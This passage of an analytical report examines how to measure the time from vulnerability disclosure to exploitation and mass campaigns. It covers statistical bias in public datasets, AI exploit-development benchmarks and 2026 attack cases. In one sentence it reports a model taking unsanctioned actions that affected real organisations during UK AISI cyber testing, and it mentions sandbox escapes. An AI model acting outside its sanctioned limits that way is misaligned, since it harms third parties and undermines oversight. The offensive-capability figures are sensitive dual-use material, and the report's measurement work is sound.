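Zero Day Clock addresses some of this in its published method, which now defines the end of the interval as the first confirmed sign of exploitation in the wild and states how many CVEs are left out. Its reproducibility guide names the public sources and gives the steps, which partly meets Martin's request for the raw data. An audit on 11 May 2026 found that the rules produce the published figures, but it did not check whether the dates are right.

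The main objections remain. The project still uses NVD publication as the disclosure date, although it warns that late publication can make exploitation wrongly appear to come before disclosure. It says it starts in 2018 because no catalogue had systematic coverage before then, but neither of its two catalogues existed in 2018 either. It also admits that incomplete observation lowers the values for 2025 and 2026, but it doesn't correct them, and it projects the yearly medians to 2028 with a fitted curve.

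Martin's numbers also call for some caution, because VulnDB is a paid product that competes with the Clock's sources. Martin concedes that a skew is nearly impossible to prove without the Clock's raw data, and could not explain why the Clock had more exploited flaws than VulnDB for 2025 and 2026 even though VulnDB had more in total.

### Fixed-window exploitation rates

The simplest remedy is to give every flaw the same amount of time. For a 90-day window:

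1. Take all the flaws disclosed in a period, including those that nobody has exploited.
2. Remove every flaw disclosed fewer than 90 days before the data end, even if attackers have already exploited it.
3. Count how many of the remaining flaws attackers exploited by day 90.
4. Divide that count by the number of remaining flaws.

The second step matters because keeping only the recent flaws that attackers have already used would bring back the bias. Reports also arrive late, so an analyst should read each group's result at the same age, for example 30 days after its window closes. Otherwise, reports on older groups will have had more time to arrive.

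*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found that 4.1% of CVEs had a public exploit within 365 days. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses fixed windows for exploitation and counts only CVEs that had been public for the whole window. Using a fixed window doesn't correct inaccurate dates, however. *Ties at the Top* (2026), which compares two systems for scoring vulnerabilities, for example, counts CISA listings within 180 days rather than attacks.

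A fixed-window rate combines how many flaws attackers exploit with how soon they do it. It can fall simply because researchers disclose many more flaws that attackers ignore. An analyst should therefore publish the count along with the rate.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) is the closest thing to a fixed-window check on the Clock, and it uses data from the Clock's main supplier. Garrity grouped CVEs by the half-year of publication and marked the groups that had not yet been watched for long enough. Roughly 200 CVEs from the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The number of published CVEs grew by 45% over the latest half-year, so the share exploited within 31 days fell. The report's totals imply about 35,000 new CVEs in the first half of 2026, which puts that share near 0.6%.

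### Survival curves

A survival curve shows the share of flaws that attackers have not exploited by each day after disclosure. It includes recent flaws for as long as they have been under observation, whereas a fixed window excludes them.

The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies to the time developers take to fix flaws in Linux. For exploitation, let n be the number of unexploited flaws still under observation just before day t, and d the number that attackers first exploit that day. The curve multiplies the daily survival shares:

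S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all days up to t

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flaws, attackers exploit 10 in the first month, which leaves 99% unexploited. Of the remaining 990, 396 are recent and have been watched for only 90 days. Attackers exploit 6 of the other 594 by the end of the year. The share still unexploited after a year is 0.99 × (588 ÷ 594), or 98%, so the estimated exploitation rate is 2.0%. Dividing the 16 known cases by 1,000 would give 1.6%, because it treats the recent flaws as if they had gone unexploited for the whole year.

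Those 396 flaws are "right-censored", meaning the analyst knows they exist and that attackers had not exploited them by day 90. Truncated data would omit them. The Zero Day Clock describes its weakness as right-censoring, but its data are truncated because it includes a flaw only after somebody has exploited it.

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) notes that the Clock's "survival curves" cover only flaws that attackers eventually exploited. Each curve therefore has to reach zero by the age of the oldest flaw in its group, and the 2026 curve ended early because its flaws were young. Attackers are known to have exploited only a small percentage of all vulnerabilities, but Tom's Hardware misread the 2026 curve as showing that no vulnerability remains unused after six weeks, compared with about 24% for the year before.

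A proper survival curve would rarely produce a median, because attackers exploit far fewer than half of all vulnerabilities. But it can give the share exploited by day 30, 90 or 365, which analysts can compare across years.

### Estimators for truncated data

When an analyst has only a list of exploited flaws, estimators for right-truncated data can still recover part of the distribution of delays. They work backwards from the longest delay, and at each delay they use only the cases from groups old enough for a delay of that length to have appeared.

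Suppose analysts have watched an older group for two years and a newer one for one year:

| Delay | Older group | Newer group |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 30 | 45 |
| 31 days to 1 year | 30 | 45 |
| 1 to 2 years | 40 | not yet observable |

Attackers seem to have sped up, because 30% of the older cases came within 30 days, compared with 50% of the newer ones. The estimator starts with the second year, which only the older group covers. In that group, 60 of 100 cases came within one year. The estimator then pools the 150 cases from both groups that came within a year, of which 75 came within 30 days. Multiplying the two shares, 0.6 × 0.5, gives an estimate of 30% within 30 days, so the apparent acceleration disappears.

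In general, let d be the number of cases with a delay of exactly u days. Let R be the number of cases with a delay of at most u, counting only flaws disclosed at least u days before the data end. Then:

F(t) ÷ F(longest window) = product of (1 − d/R) over all delays u longer than t

The method assumes that the newer group's missing delays will resemble the older group's, which is a poor assumption if attackers have changed. It's safer to compare the groups over the period for which both have data. In this example, half of the first-year cases in each group came within 30 days. Neither calculation shows what share of all vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, because the unexploited ones are not on the list.

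### Why one average is not enough

Of the 75,807 vulnerabilities that Householder and colleagues studied, 3,164 had public exploit code. The median time to publication of that code was 2 days and the mean was 91. If the faster half took about one day on average, the slower half must have averaged about 181 days. Neither the median nor the mean describes a typical case from the slower half. If the slower half had taken half as long, the mean would have dropped to about 46 days, while the median might not have changed.

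When delays are calculated from exploitation dates, zero-days and n-days have opposite signs and offset each other in an average. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore report positive and negative delays separately. A useful summary gives the number of zero-days, the number of n-days, and the median and spread of the n-day delays.

The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) show what a combined figure can hide. These groups use the date of exploitation:

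| Delay from CVE publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 | 116 |
| 1–31 days | 80 | 75 |
| 32–365 days | 228 | 156 |
| More than 1 year | 320 | 148 |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share exploited within 31 days, including zero-days, barely changed, from 38.0% in 2025 to 38.6% in the first half of 2026. But the zero-day share fell from 29% to 23%, while the share of n-days exploited in their first month rose from 13% to 20%. Attackers began exploiting almost as many n-days within a month of publication in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. The growth in new CVEs probably explains some of that increase, and quicker reporting may explain more, but this is where faster exploit development would show up in the data.

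### How much of the fall survives

No published reanalysis appears to correct the Clock's series for truncation, so nobody can reliably say what percentage of the trend is real. Mayoral-Vilches came closest to an independent check, using 1,632 exploited flaws from the European Union's vulnerability database. The median time from CVE publication to listing fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023.

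This is less independent than it sounds, because 99.8% of those flaws are also in CISA's catalogue, as Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges. Most of the 2021 flaws became public before that catalogue opened, so the fall from 24 days to 5 is the better evidence. That fall could reflect faster listing as well as faster attacks. Truncation probably had only a small effect, since even the 2023 flaws had been public for at least two and a half years.

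The fall from 771 days in 2018 to 68 in 2021 is not a usable measure of attackers' speed because it is too closely tied to the start of the catalogues. The evidence for some shortening between 2022 and 2023 is better, although the size of the change is uncertain. After 2023, the Clock's median could fall by only 5.3 more days, and truncation could account for that. Garrity's flat 31-day counts for 2024 to 2026 show no general acceleration in early exploitation, but the rise in quickly exploited n-days could be the start of a narrower acceleration.

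## Timing exploit development in AI capability tests

Researchers can time exploit development directly in capability tests, whereas public records don't show how long attackers spend on it. They put vulnerable software on an isolated machine, let an AI agent (a language model that can run programs and act on the results) work on it, and record how long the agent takes to produce a working exploit.

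The most detailed timings of 2026 come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested six of its models on 18 recent patches for SpiderMonkey, the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The strongest was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. It triggered 14 of the patched flaws, the first in about 12 minutes, and built working exploits for eight. It built the first exploit in just under an hour and finished all eight in roughly 12 hours.

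These times depend heavily on the design of the test. An agent will finish sooner if it starts with a detailed description of the flaw or only has to crash the program.

### What the agent gets and what it has to do

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. *ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs.

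| Test | The agent starts with | Success | Limit per run | Runs per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | The fix to the source code, and builds from before and after it | Reading a protected secret | 3 million tokens for each stage | 3 for each stage |
| ExploitBench | A description, the source code and the patch | Running code of the agent's choice (the top step of 16) | 300 turns | 3 |
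| ExploitGym | The source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Reading a protected secret by means of the intended flaw | 2 hours | 1 |

A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and a turn is one round of reasoning followed by one action.

Small differences in the starting material affect the measured times. Developers often publish a patch together with a test that triggers the flaw. Xiao and colleagues removed these tests, while Lee and Brumley left them in. ExploitGym supplies a triggering input for every flaw, so its timing excludes the work of finding one, which Xiao and colleagues consider one of the hardest steps.

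Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, includes tests at both extremes. In one, the agent was given known crashes in Firefox and produced full exploits in 245 of 250 runs. In the other, it had to find new flaws in fully patched open-source software without any clues, and it reached the top score on 17 of roughly 830 targets. The software and scoring also differed, so the missing clues don't explain the whole gap, but neither result is much help in predicting how the model would do on the other task.

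The definition of success has just as large an effect. All nine models in ExploitBench could reach the flawed code in at least 38 of the 41 cases, but in the main test only Mythos Preview ran its own code, which it did for 18 flaws. Averaging over the steps hides this difference. According to Mosk, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave Mythos Preview 57.2 on ExploitBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7, which makes the models look fairly close, yet GPT-5.5 never reached the top step in Lee and Brumley's main test. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) stops timing when the agent has achieved one of five building blocks of an exploit, so its times understate how long a complete exploit takes.

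Agents can also succeed by exploiting a flaw other than the intended one. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 ExploitGym tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them. Either kind of exploit would be useful to an attacker, but only the 157 belong in a measurement of how quickly a particular disclosure leads to an exploit.

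Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of hours because clock time partly depends on how fast the AI company's servers respond. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 137 turns and 33 minutes to reach the patched code, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took 144 turns and almost four hours. A limit on turns is fairer for comparing models, but hours are the right unit for measuring how long an attack takes, since slow servers delay attackers too.

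The test must also keep the agent away from real systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to allow internet access in its cyber tests but no longer does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

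### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose an agent attempts a task that would take a human expert 24 hours. Each run has an elapsed time of two hours and a computing cost of $50, and the success rate is 10%, so the average computing cost per success is $500. The 24 hours of human work measure how hard the task is. It would be misleading to say that the agent does 24 hours of work in two hours, because it usually fails.

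Computing cost depends on both the model and the software around it. GPT-5.5 cost about $51 per run in ExploitBench's standard set-up and $10 with OpenAI's own Codex program, with which it also reached the top step on one flaw. Prices differ even more between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. But DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the simulated attack, and cost per success can't be calculated if no run succeeds.

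Xiao and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, without the source code. The model crashed the system with 18 of them, the first in 31 minutes and all within six hours. With eight of the flaws, it then gained full control of the machine, at an average cost of only about $2,000 each.

### Failed and parallel runs

Let p be the probability that a run succeeds and d its duration. If the runs are independent and each one starts when the last has finished, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average, so:

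expected wait = d ÷ p

With a 10% success rate and two hours per run, the expected wait is 20 hours. An attacker who can pay for n runs at once doesn't have to wait that long:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run independently has a 10% chance of success within two hours, ten parallel runs have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success in that time. Reaching 95% takes 29 runs. Running ten attempts in parallel is faster but costs more than running them in sequence, because an attacker who stops at the first success needs only 6.5 runs on average, with a maximum of ten.

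Successful runs often end early, while failed ones use up the whole limit. If a successful run takes s hours on average and a failed run takes b hours, then:

expected wait = s + b × (1 − p) ÷ p

With s = 0.5, b = 2 and p = 10%, the wait is 18.5 hours. The successful runs take 30 minutes on average, and reporting only that figure would be the same kind of error as right truncation in the public records.

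In Lee and Brumley's tests, Mythos Preview took an average of about two hours to get past V8's main internal barrier, but only a third of its runs got that far.

A survival curve handles failures better. If three runs out of ten succeed after 20, 40 and 60 minutes and the other seven reach a two-hour limit, the curve shows a 30% success rate within two hours and no median time to success. The seven unfinished runs are right-censored, because they might have succeeded with more time. If the agent gives up early, it's safer to count the run as unsuccessful for the whole two hours. Censoring it when the agent quits would assume that its chances were as good as those of the runs still going, when the agent probably gave up because it was stuck.

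The formulas for repeated runs can also be badly wrong if the success rate is an average over different flaws. If an agent always exploits one flaw out of ten and never exploits the other nine, its average success rate is 10%. Running it ten times on a randomly chosen flaw still gives a 10% chance of success, not the 65% the formula predicts.

Real models fall between these extremes. When Xiao and colleagues ran Mythos Preview 50 times on each of the 18 Firefox flaws, it triggered seven of them in every run, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so for only one. Testers should therefore publish a success rate for each flaw and use it to estimate the benefit of more runs.

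The headline times from the Firefox test include some parallel work. For each flaw, Xiao and colleagues made three runs at triggering it, gave the fastest run's result to three new runs that tried to build an exploit, and added together the fastest times from the two stages. If run times followed an exponential distribution, the fastest of three would take a third as long on average as a single run. The 12-hour figure for all eight exploits also assumes that work on every flaw starts at the same time. An attacker with enough money could arrange this, but one agent working through the patches one by one would take much longer.

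### Simulated attacks and human time

AISI's tests cover other stages of an attack besides writing an exploit. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in which the agent must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

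A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The difference between versions could be due to chance because there were so few attempts. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 7–65% for the first version and 26–88% for the newer one. The newer version also finished a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had never done.

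These results don't show how much faster the model is than a person, because AISI plots the model's progress against tokens rather than hours, and the 20-hour figure for human work is an estimate. The token limit also affects the results. When AISI tested seven earlier models, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

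A time horizon compares models across many tasks by the length of task each can complete with a given probability, where length is the time human experts need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes. This figure doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, which might be two minutes or two hours.

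METR, a non-profit that developed a widely used version of this method, fits a curve to the success rates. If t is the time a human needs and H is the 50% horizon, then:

probability of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/H)^β]

The number β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. At t = H the probability is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/H)^β has to equal 0.25, so with β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of three hours would then have an 80% horizon of 45 minutes.

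Success rates and token limits matter when comparing studies. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research tested models with the help of ten security professionals. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached a time horizon of about three hours at a 50% success rate, with a limit of two million tokens. AISI's figure is for an 80% success rate and a slightly higher token limit.

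The growth rates are easier to compare. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, or about fourfold growth per year. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth per year. Its estimate three months earlier was 8 months, or less than threefold growth per year. These rates describe how quickly models become able to complete longer tasks. They don't mean that exploit development takes a quarter or a sixth as long each year.

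AISI's tasks are also too short to measure the newest models' time horizons. The longest takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so its horizon could be slightly above 12 hours or far above it. AISI measured human times for just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

Estimates of how hard a flaw is to exploit can mislead defenders. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Xiao and colleagues' test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview crashed the system with 13 of them.

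Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a similar problem with older cyber tests, on which GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored near the maximum. The gap between them became clear only on harder tests such as ExploitBench. But Mythos 5.1 has already produced full exploits in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 flaws at least once in three attempts, but this is hard to compare with Mythos 5.1's result, which counts individual runs, half of them with prompts to keep trying.

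The ExploitGym test is the most useful part of the Mythos 5.1 system card for timing, because Anthropic reports the number of successes under both a two-hour and a six-hour limit. This gives two points on a curve of success over time. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding flaws, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

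### Timing people with and without AI

Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. Xiao and colleagues compare their results with Mandiant's finding that 16 of 25 flaws went unexploited for a month or more after the patch. But that time covers much more than writing an exploit, so subtracting an agent's one hour from a month would greatly exaggerate the uplift.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. Researchers would recruit people with similar skills, randomly assign half of them to work with AI, and give everyone the same flaw, tools and time limit. A third group of AI agents working alone would show whether the people still contribute anything.

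Failures need care here too. Suppose there are 40 people in each group and a limit of eight hours. With AI, 24 people finish in three hours on average. Without it, 10 finish in four hours on average. Comparing only those who finished gives an uplift of one hour. Counting each failure as eight hours gives:

- with AI: (24 × 3 + 16 × 8) ÷ 40 = 5 hours
- without AI: (10 × 4 + 30 × 8) ÷ 40 = 7 hours

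The uplift within the eight-hour limit is two hours, but the full uplift could be larger because many of the people without AI might have needed days to finish.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon's security teams tried to use the company's model to write malware and find unknown flaws. The exercise tested whether the model would help and how well its safeguards worked. Although people took part, that alone doesn't make it an uplift trial. The paper doesn't include a timed comparison with people working without the model, so it can't be used to calculate uplift in hours.

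### When a rumour starts the clock

In most of these tests, the agent gets the patch or a description of the flaw. A case from August 2026 suggests that much less information may be enough. Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, used AI agents to find a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as saying that this would have made it possible to exploit the flaw well before the public patch. The programmer Simon Willison commented that such speed seems incompatible with embargoes, in which open-source developers discuss a flaw privately until a fix is ready.

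This is one expert's experience with one flaw, and the quoted account omits the number of attempts and the time they took. The agents might also have found the flaw without the rumour. A controlled test could settle this by giving agents the same flaws with no hint, a one-sentence hint, a full description or the patch, and comparing the success curves.

If rumours are enough, the date of disclosure becomes a poor guide to when attackers start work. Let H be the day an attacker gets the first useful hint, D the day of disclosure and W the time needed to build an exploit. Then:

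time from disclosure to working exploit = (H − D) + W

Suppose a rumour about the hypothetical flaw spreads ten days before disclosure. An attacker who needs 12 days to build an exploit has one two days after disclosure. An attacker who needs one day has it nine days before disclosure, and using it immediately turns the n-day into a zero-day. Analysts might conclude that this attacker discovered the flaw independently rather than working quickly from a leak. Once W is close to zero, the exploit's timing relative to disclosure depends almost entirely on how early information leaks, and further improvements in AI will barely change it.

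Exploit development can start before a patch is released, even without a rumour of the flaw. Mozilla publishes Firefox fixes in the browser's source code before it releases them to users, with a median gap of 19 days for the flaws Xiao and colleagues studied. Their fastest exploit came less than an hour after the fix was published, about 18 days before the patched browser was released. The time to exploit is therefore under +1 hour if measured from the fix's publication, or about −18 days if measured from the browser's release. Analysts should record the first public trace of a flaw as well as its disclosure date.

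### What the times leave out

Some test times are too short because the tests omit work that a real attacker would have to do. Xiao and colleagues tested Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, so a real attack would also have to get past the browser's other defences. In the Windows test, software spent about two hours analysing the system files before the agents started. ExploitGym's standard set-up turns off several common protections.

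Writing an exploit that works on one machine is also easier than writing one that works on thousands. Lee and Brumley give the agent a fixed version of V8 and exclude reliability on other versions. Their grader does rerun each exploit with a different memory layout, which rules out some that work only by luck. Cheng and colleagues report that, for one flaw, Mythos Preview produced a more dependable exploit than the publicly known ones, but this doesn't show how the exploit would perform on computers with different software and settings.

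AISI's simulated network has no active defenders, and an agent faces no penalty for triggering an alarm. The agent also starts with access to the network. Against a real company, it might have to work more slowly to avoid detection, or it might lose its access partway through and have to start again. None of these tests includes choosing targets or delivering the exploit to them.

Other choices make the models look weaker or less dangerous than they are. Token limits stop runs that might have succeeded, and AISI deliberately uses a simple set-up that a determined attacker could improve. The 41 flaws in ExploitBench are public, so models may have learned relevant techniques from published accounts, but real attackers can use those accounts too.

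Anthropic turned off its safeguards for the Mythos 5.1 tests. Blocked cyber requests to the public version, Fable 5.1, normally go to the older Opus 4.8, so most users would get much weaker help. That protection may not last long, since AISI found that the best downloadable models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Developers can't withdraw downloadable models or monitor how people use them.

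## Measuring the time from a working exploit to a campaign

Most capability tests end when an agent has a working exploit on a test machine. An attacker who wants to break into hundreds of organisations still has a lot of work to do after that, and faster exploit development doesn't shorten it. For the hypothetical flaw, 25 of the 30 days before the campaign come after the first attack.

### What attackers do after writing an exploit

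Analysts usually divide attacks into stages with frameworks such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE's ATT&CK. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that these frameworks describe behaviour people have already observed. It proposes profiling attackers by technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. An attacker with a working exploit can still lack the organisation, infrastructure, money or time for a campaign.

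The remaining work falls into five parts:

- Attackers make the exploit reliable, so that it works on machines with different versions and settings.
- They find targets by listing the machines that run the affected software and dropping those they can't or don't want to attack.
- They build infrastructure, such as servers that launch the attacks and relays that hide where the attacks come from.
- They move through each victim's network from the first machine to more valuable ones.
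- They turn access into money or intelligence, for example by demanding a ransom, selling the access or copying documents.

Attackers usually have to make the exploit reliable, choose targets and set up infrastructure before a campaign starts. They move through networks and profit from access separately at each victim, so these steps delay the campaign only if attackers first test the whole operation on a few victims.

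AI can help with much of this work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who used agents alongside deliberately vulnerable test machines, apparently to make AI-written exploits more reliable. APT27, a group linked to China, used Google's Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relays. Other attackers asked models for the organisational charts of large companies.

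AI can speed up one part of an attack while a person still does another. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified a Chinese-speaking attacker whose AI agent chose targets, found exploit tools and started attacks by itself. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* quotes Unit 42 as saying the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". But the confirmed break-ins came from manual exploitation.

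### How much a faster exploit helps

Let W be the time needed to develop the exploit and R the time for everything else before the campaign. If AI makes exploit development s times faster and the stages follow one another, then:

time-to-campaign = W/s + R

Suppose the attacker in the invented example spends all of the first 5 days developing the exploit. If that work went ten times faster, the campaign would start on day 5/10 + 25 = 25.5 instead of day 30. Time-to-first-exploit would fall by 90%, but time-to-campaign would fall by only 15%. Even if developing the exploit took no time, the campaign would not start until day 25. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

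The benefit is much larger if AI speeds up other stages too. The table splits the 30 days in one possible way:

| Stage | Without AI | Exploit development 10 times faster | Reliability and targeting also 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the exploit | 5 days | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Making it reliable | 8 days | 8 | 0.8 |
| Finding targets | 5 days | 5 | 0.5 |
| Building infrastructure | 6 days | 6 | 6 |
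| Trying it on a few victims | 6 days | 6 | 6 |
| Campaign starts | Day 30 | Day 25.5 | Day 13.8 |

Attackers can also work on several stages at once. Suppose one team spends 18 days on the exploit, its reliability and the targets, while another spends 24 days building the infrastructure. The teams then run a 6-day trial together. The campaign starts on day 30 because the trial can't begin until the infrastructure is ready. Developing the exploit ten times faster cuts the first team's work to 13.5 days, but the campaign still starts on day 30.

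### Choosing a threshold

The threshold for a campaign is k organisations hit within seven days, sustained for w weeks. Suppose the count for the invented flaw starts at 1 on day 5 and grows tenfold every 12.5 days. If E is the day of the first attack and g is the number of days the count takes to grow tenfold, then:

time-to-campaign = E + g × log₁₀(k)

A threshold of 100 gives 5 + 12.5 × 2 = 30 days, compared with 17.5 days for a threshold of 10 and 42.5 for 1,000. AI could lower E by speeding up the exploit, and could separately lower g by improving targeting and automation. At a threshold of 100, halving g would bring the campaign forward by 12.5 days, nearly three times as much as the tenfold faster exploit would.

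Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report that, in Bilge and Dumitraş's 2012 study, attack volume rose by up to five orders of magnitude after disclosure. If a rise of that size took 50 days at a steady growth rate, each tenfold increase in the threshold would delay the campaign date by 10 days.

However, five orders of magnitude is the maximum increase, and it refers to attacks rather than organisations. One attacker can attack the same organisation thousands of times, so the number of organisations attacked may have grown much less. These attacks also took place long before attackers had capable language models, so a steep rise after disclosure is not by itself evidence of AI use.

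A one-day burst can pass a test with w = 1. If attackers hit 100 organisations on a single day and then stop, that day remains in the seven-day count for a week, so excluding the burst requires w = 2. GreyNoise's *At The Edge* (2026), a bulletin from a company that runs sensors across the internet, describes such a burst. In a window of about ten days, 65 malicious sources attacked one flaw, but every day except one had a single source or none.

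### Choosing the evidence

The count also depends on whether "hit" means an attempt, a break-in or a reported break-in. Suppose the 100 organisations counted by day 30 all had confirmed break-ins, and attackers try ten organisations for each one they get into. Attempts then reach 100 on day 17.5. If only one victim in ten reports the break-in, 20 days after it happens, reports don't reach 100 until day 62.5, assuming the attacks keep growing. The same attacks can therefore have a time-to-campaign of 17.5, 30 or 62.5 days.

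Decoy servers and scanning sensors record exactly when attempts reach them, but how soon they record the first one depends on how many are deployed. If attackers try 1,000 out of a million addresses each day at random, a network of 20 decoys records its first attack after 50 days on average, and a network of 1,000 after about one day. Attackers who work from a list of known targets may never try a decoy that doesn't resemble the affected product.

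Sensors can also detect attempts to exploit a flaw before it is disclosed. According to GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation*, the company's sensors caught one such attempt against a Citrix gateway on 24 September 2026. GreyNoise had no detection rule for the flaw, but its system flagged the behaviour as malicious within seconds.

Victim counts are better evidence of damage but harder to get. Incident reports usually contain the most detail about a break-in, including what the attacker did afterwards, but they often come out late and cover only victims who noticed the attack and agreed to publish. An analyst should choose one type of evidence for the headline figure and use it for every flaw in the comparison.

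### PaperCut, August and September 2026

The recent campaign with the best-documented dates targeted PaperCut, which makes printer management software. Attackers were already exploiting two flaws in the software when the company issued emergency patches on 27 August, according to SC Media. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes a different attacker, probably Russian-speaking, who began developing exploits with AI four days after the patches. The attacker later used hundreds of AI agents, which ran a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex program.

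| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut issues patches |
| 31 August | The attacker begins work in an empty workspace |
| Just under 4 hours later | First control of a real victim's server |
| About 2 hours after that | First administrator access to a victim's whole network |
| 1 September, 08:30 UTC | The full campaign begins, with 11 organisations compromised in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
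| 2 September, 15:45 UTC | The total reaches at least 440 servers, at 395 identified organisations |

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files from the same operation. Within hours, the attacker had turned research on the patch into a tool that could attack many servers at once, and was running it on increasingly large sets of targets. The files include code for filtering targets, classifying failures and retrying. Most exploit tests leave out this targeting and reliability work.

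The campaign started about five days after the patch, but the attacker needed less than four hours to go from nothing to a first victim. Doing that work ten times faster would have saved at most 3.6 hours. Most of the five days had passed before the attacker began. Once work started, the campaign was under way within 8.5 to 32.5 hours, depending on what time the attacker began on 31 August.

The attacker had done some of the work before the exploit was ready. GreyNoise had seen attacks on other companies' products from the same internet address since early July, and the attacker's list of countries to avoid came from earlier campaigns. The attacker also built target lists while the exploit was still in development. A newcomer would have needed more time, and nobody knows how long the same attacker would have taken without AI.

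The case also exposes a weakness in the definition of time-to-campaign, because the rule meant to exclude brief bursts of scanning can also exclude a short campaign. In one of the year's best-documented mass break-ins, the attacker compromised 395 organisations in about 31 hours. If nobody else attacked, the seven-day count would fall to zero on 9 September, so the campaign would fail any test with w = 2.

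Analysts can avoid this by using the w-week rule only for attempts. For confirmed victims, a cumulative count works better:

time-to-campaign = (day on which the k-th organisation is compromised) − D

With k = 100, this gives five days for PaperCut. The monetization stage still has no date. In The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026), Nevan Beal of Blackpoint said the company could not confirm the campaign's goal.

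### PHP2Shell, October 2026

PHP2Shell is the nickname of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. PHP's developers scheduled the patches for 14:00 UTC on 21 October (Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*), but word of the flaws leaked before then. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, based on data from Amazon's network of decoys, and the start of mass activity to shortly after the patches.

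Other decoys give a later date. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first request that looked like an exploit arrived about 16 hours before the patch. OffSeq's decoys recorded only nine source addresses in the first 48 hours, so a threshold of ten sources would not have been reached in that time. Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts over roughly the same period. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded so far.

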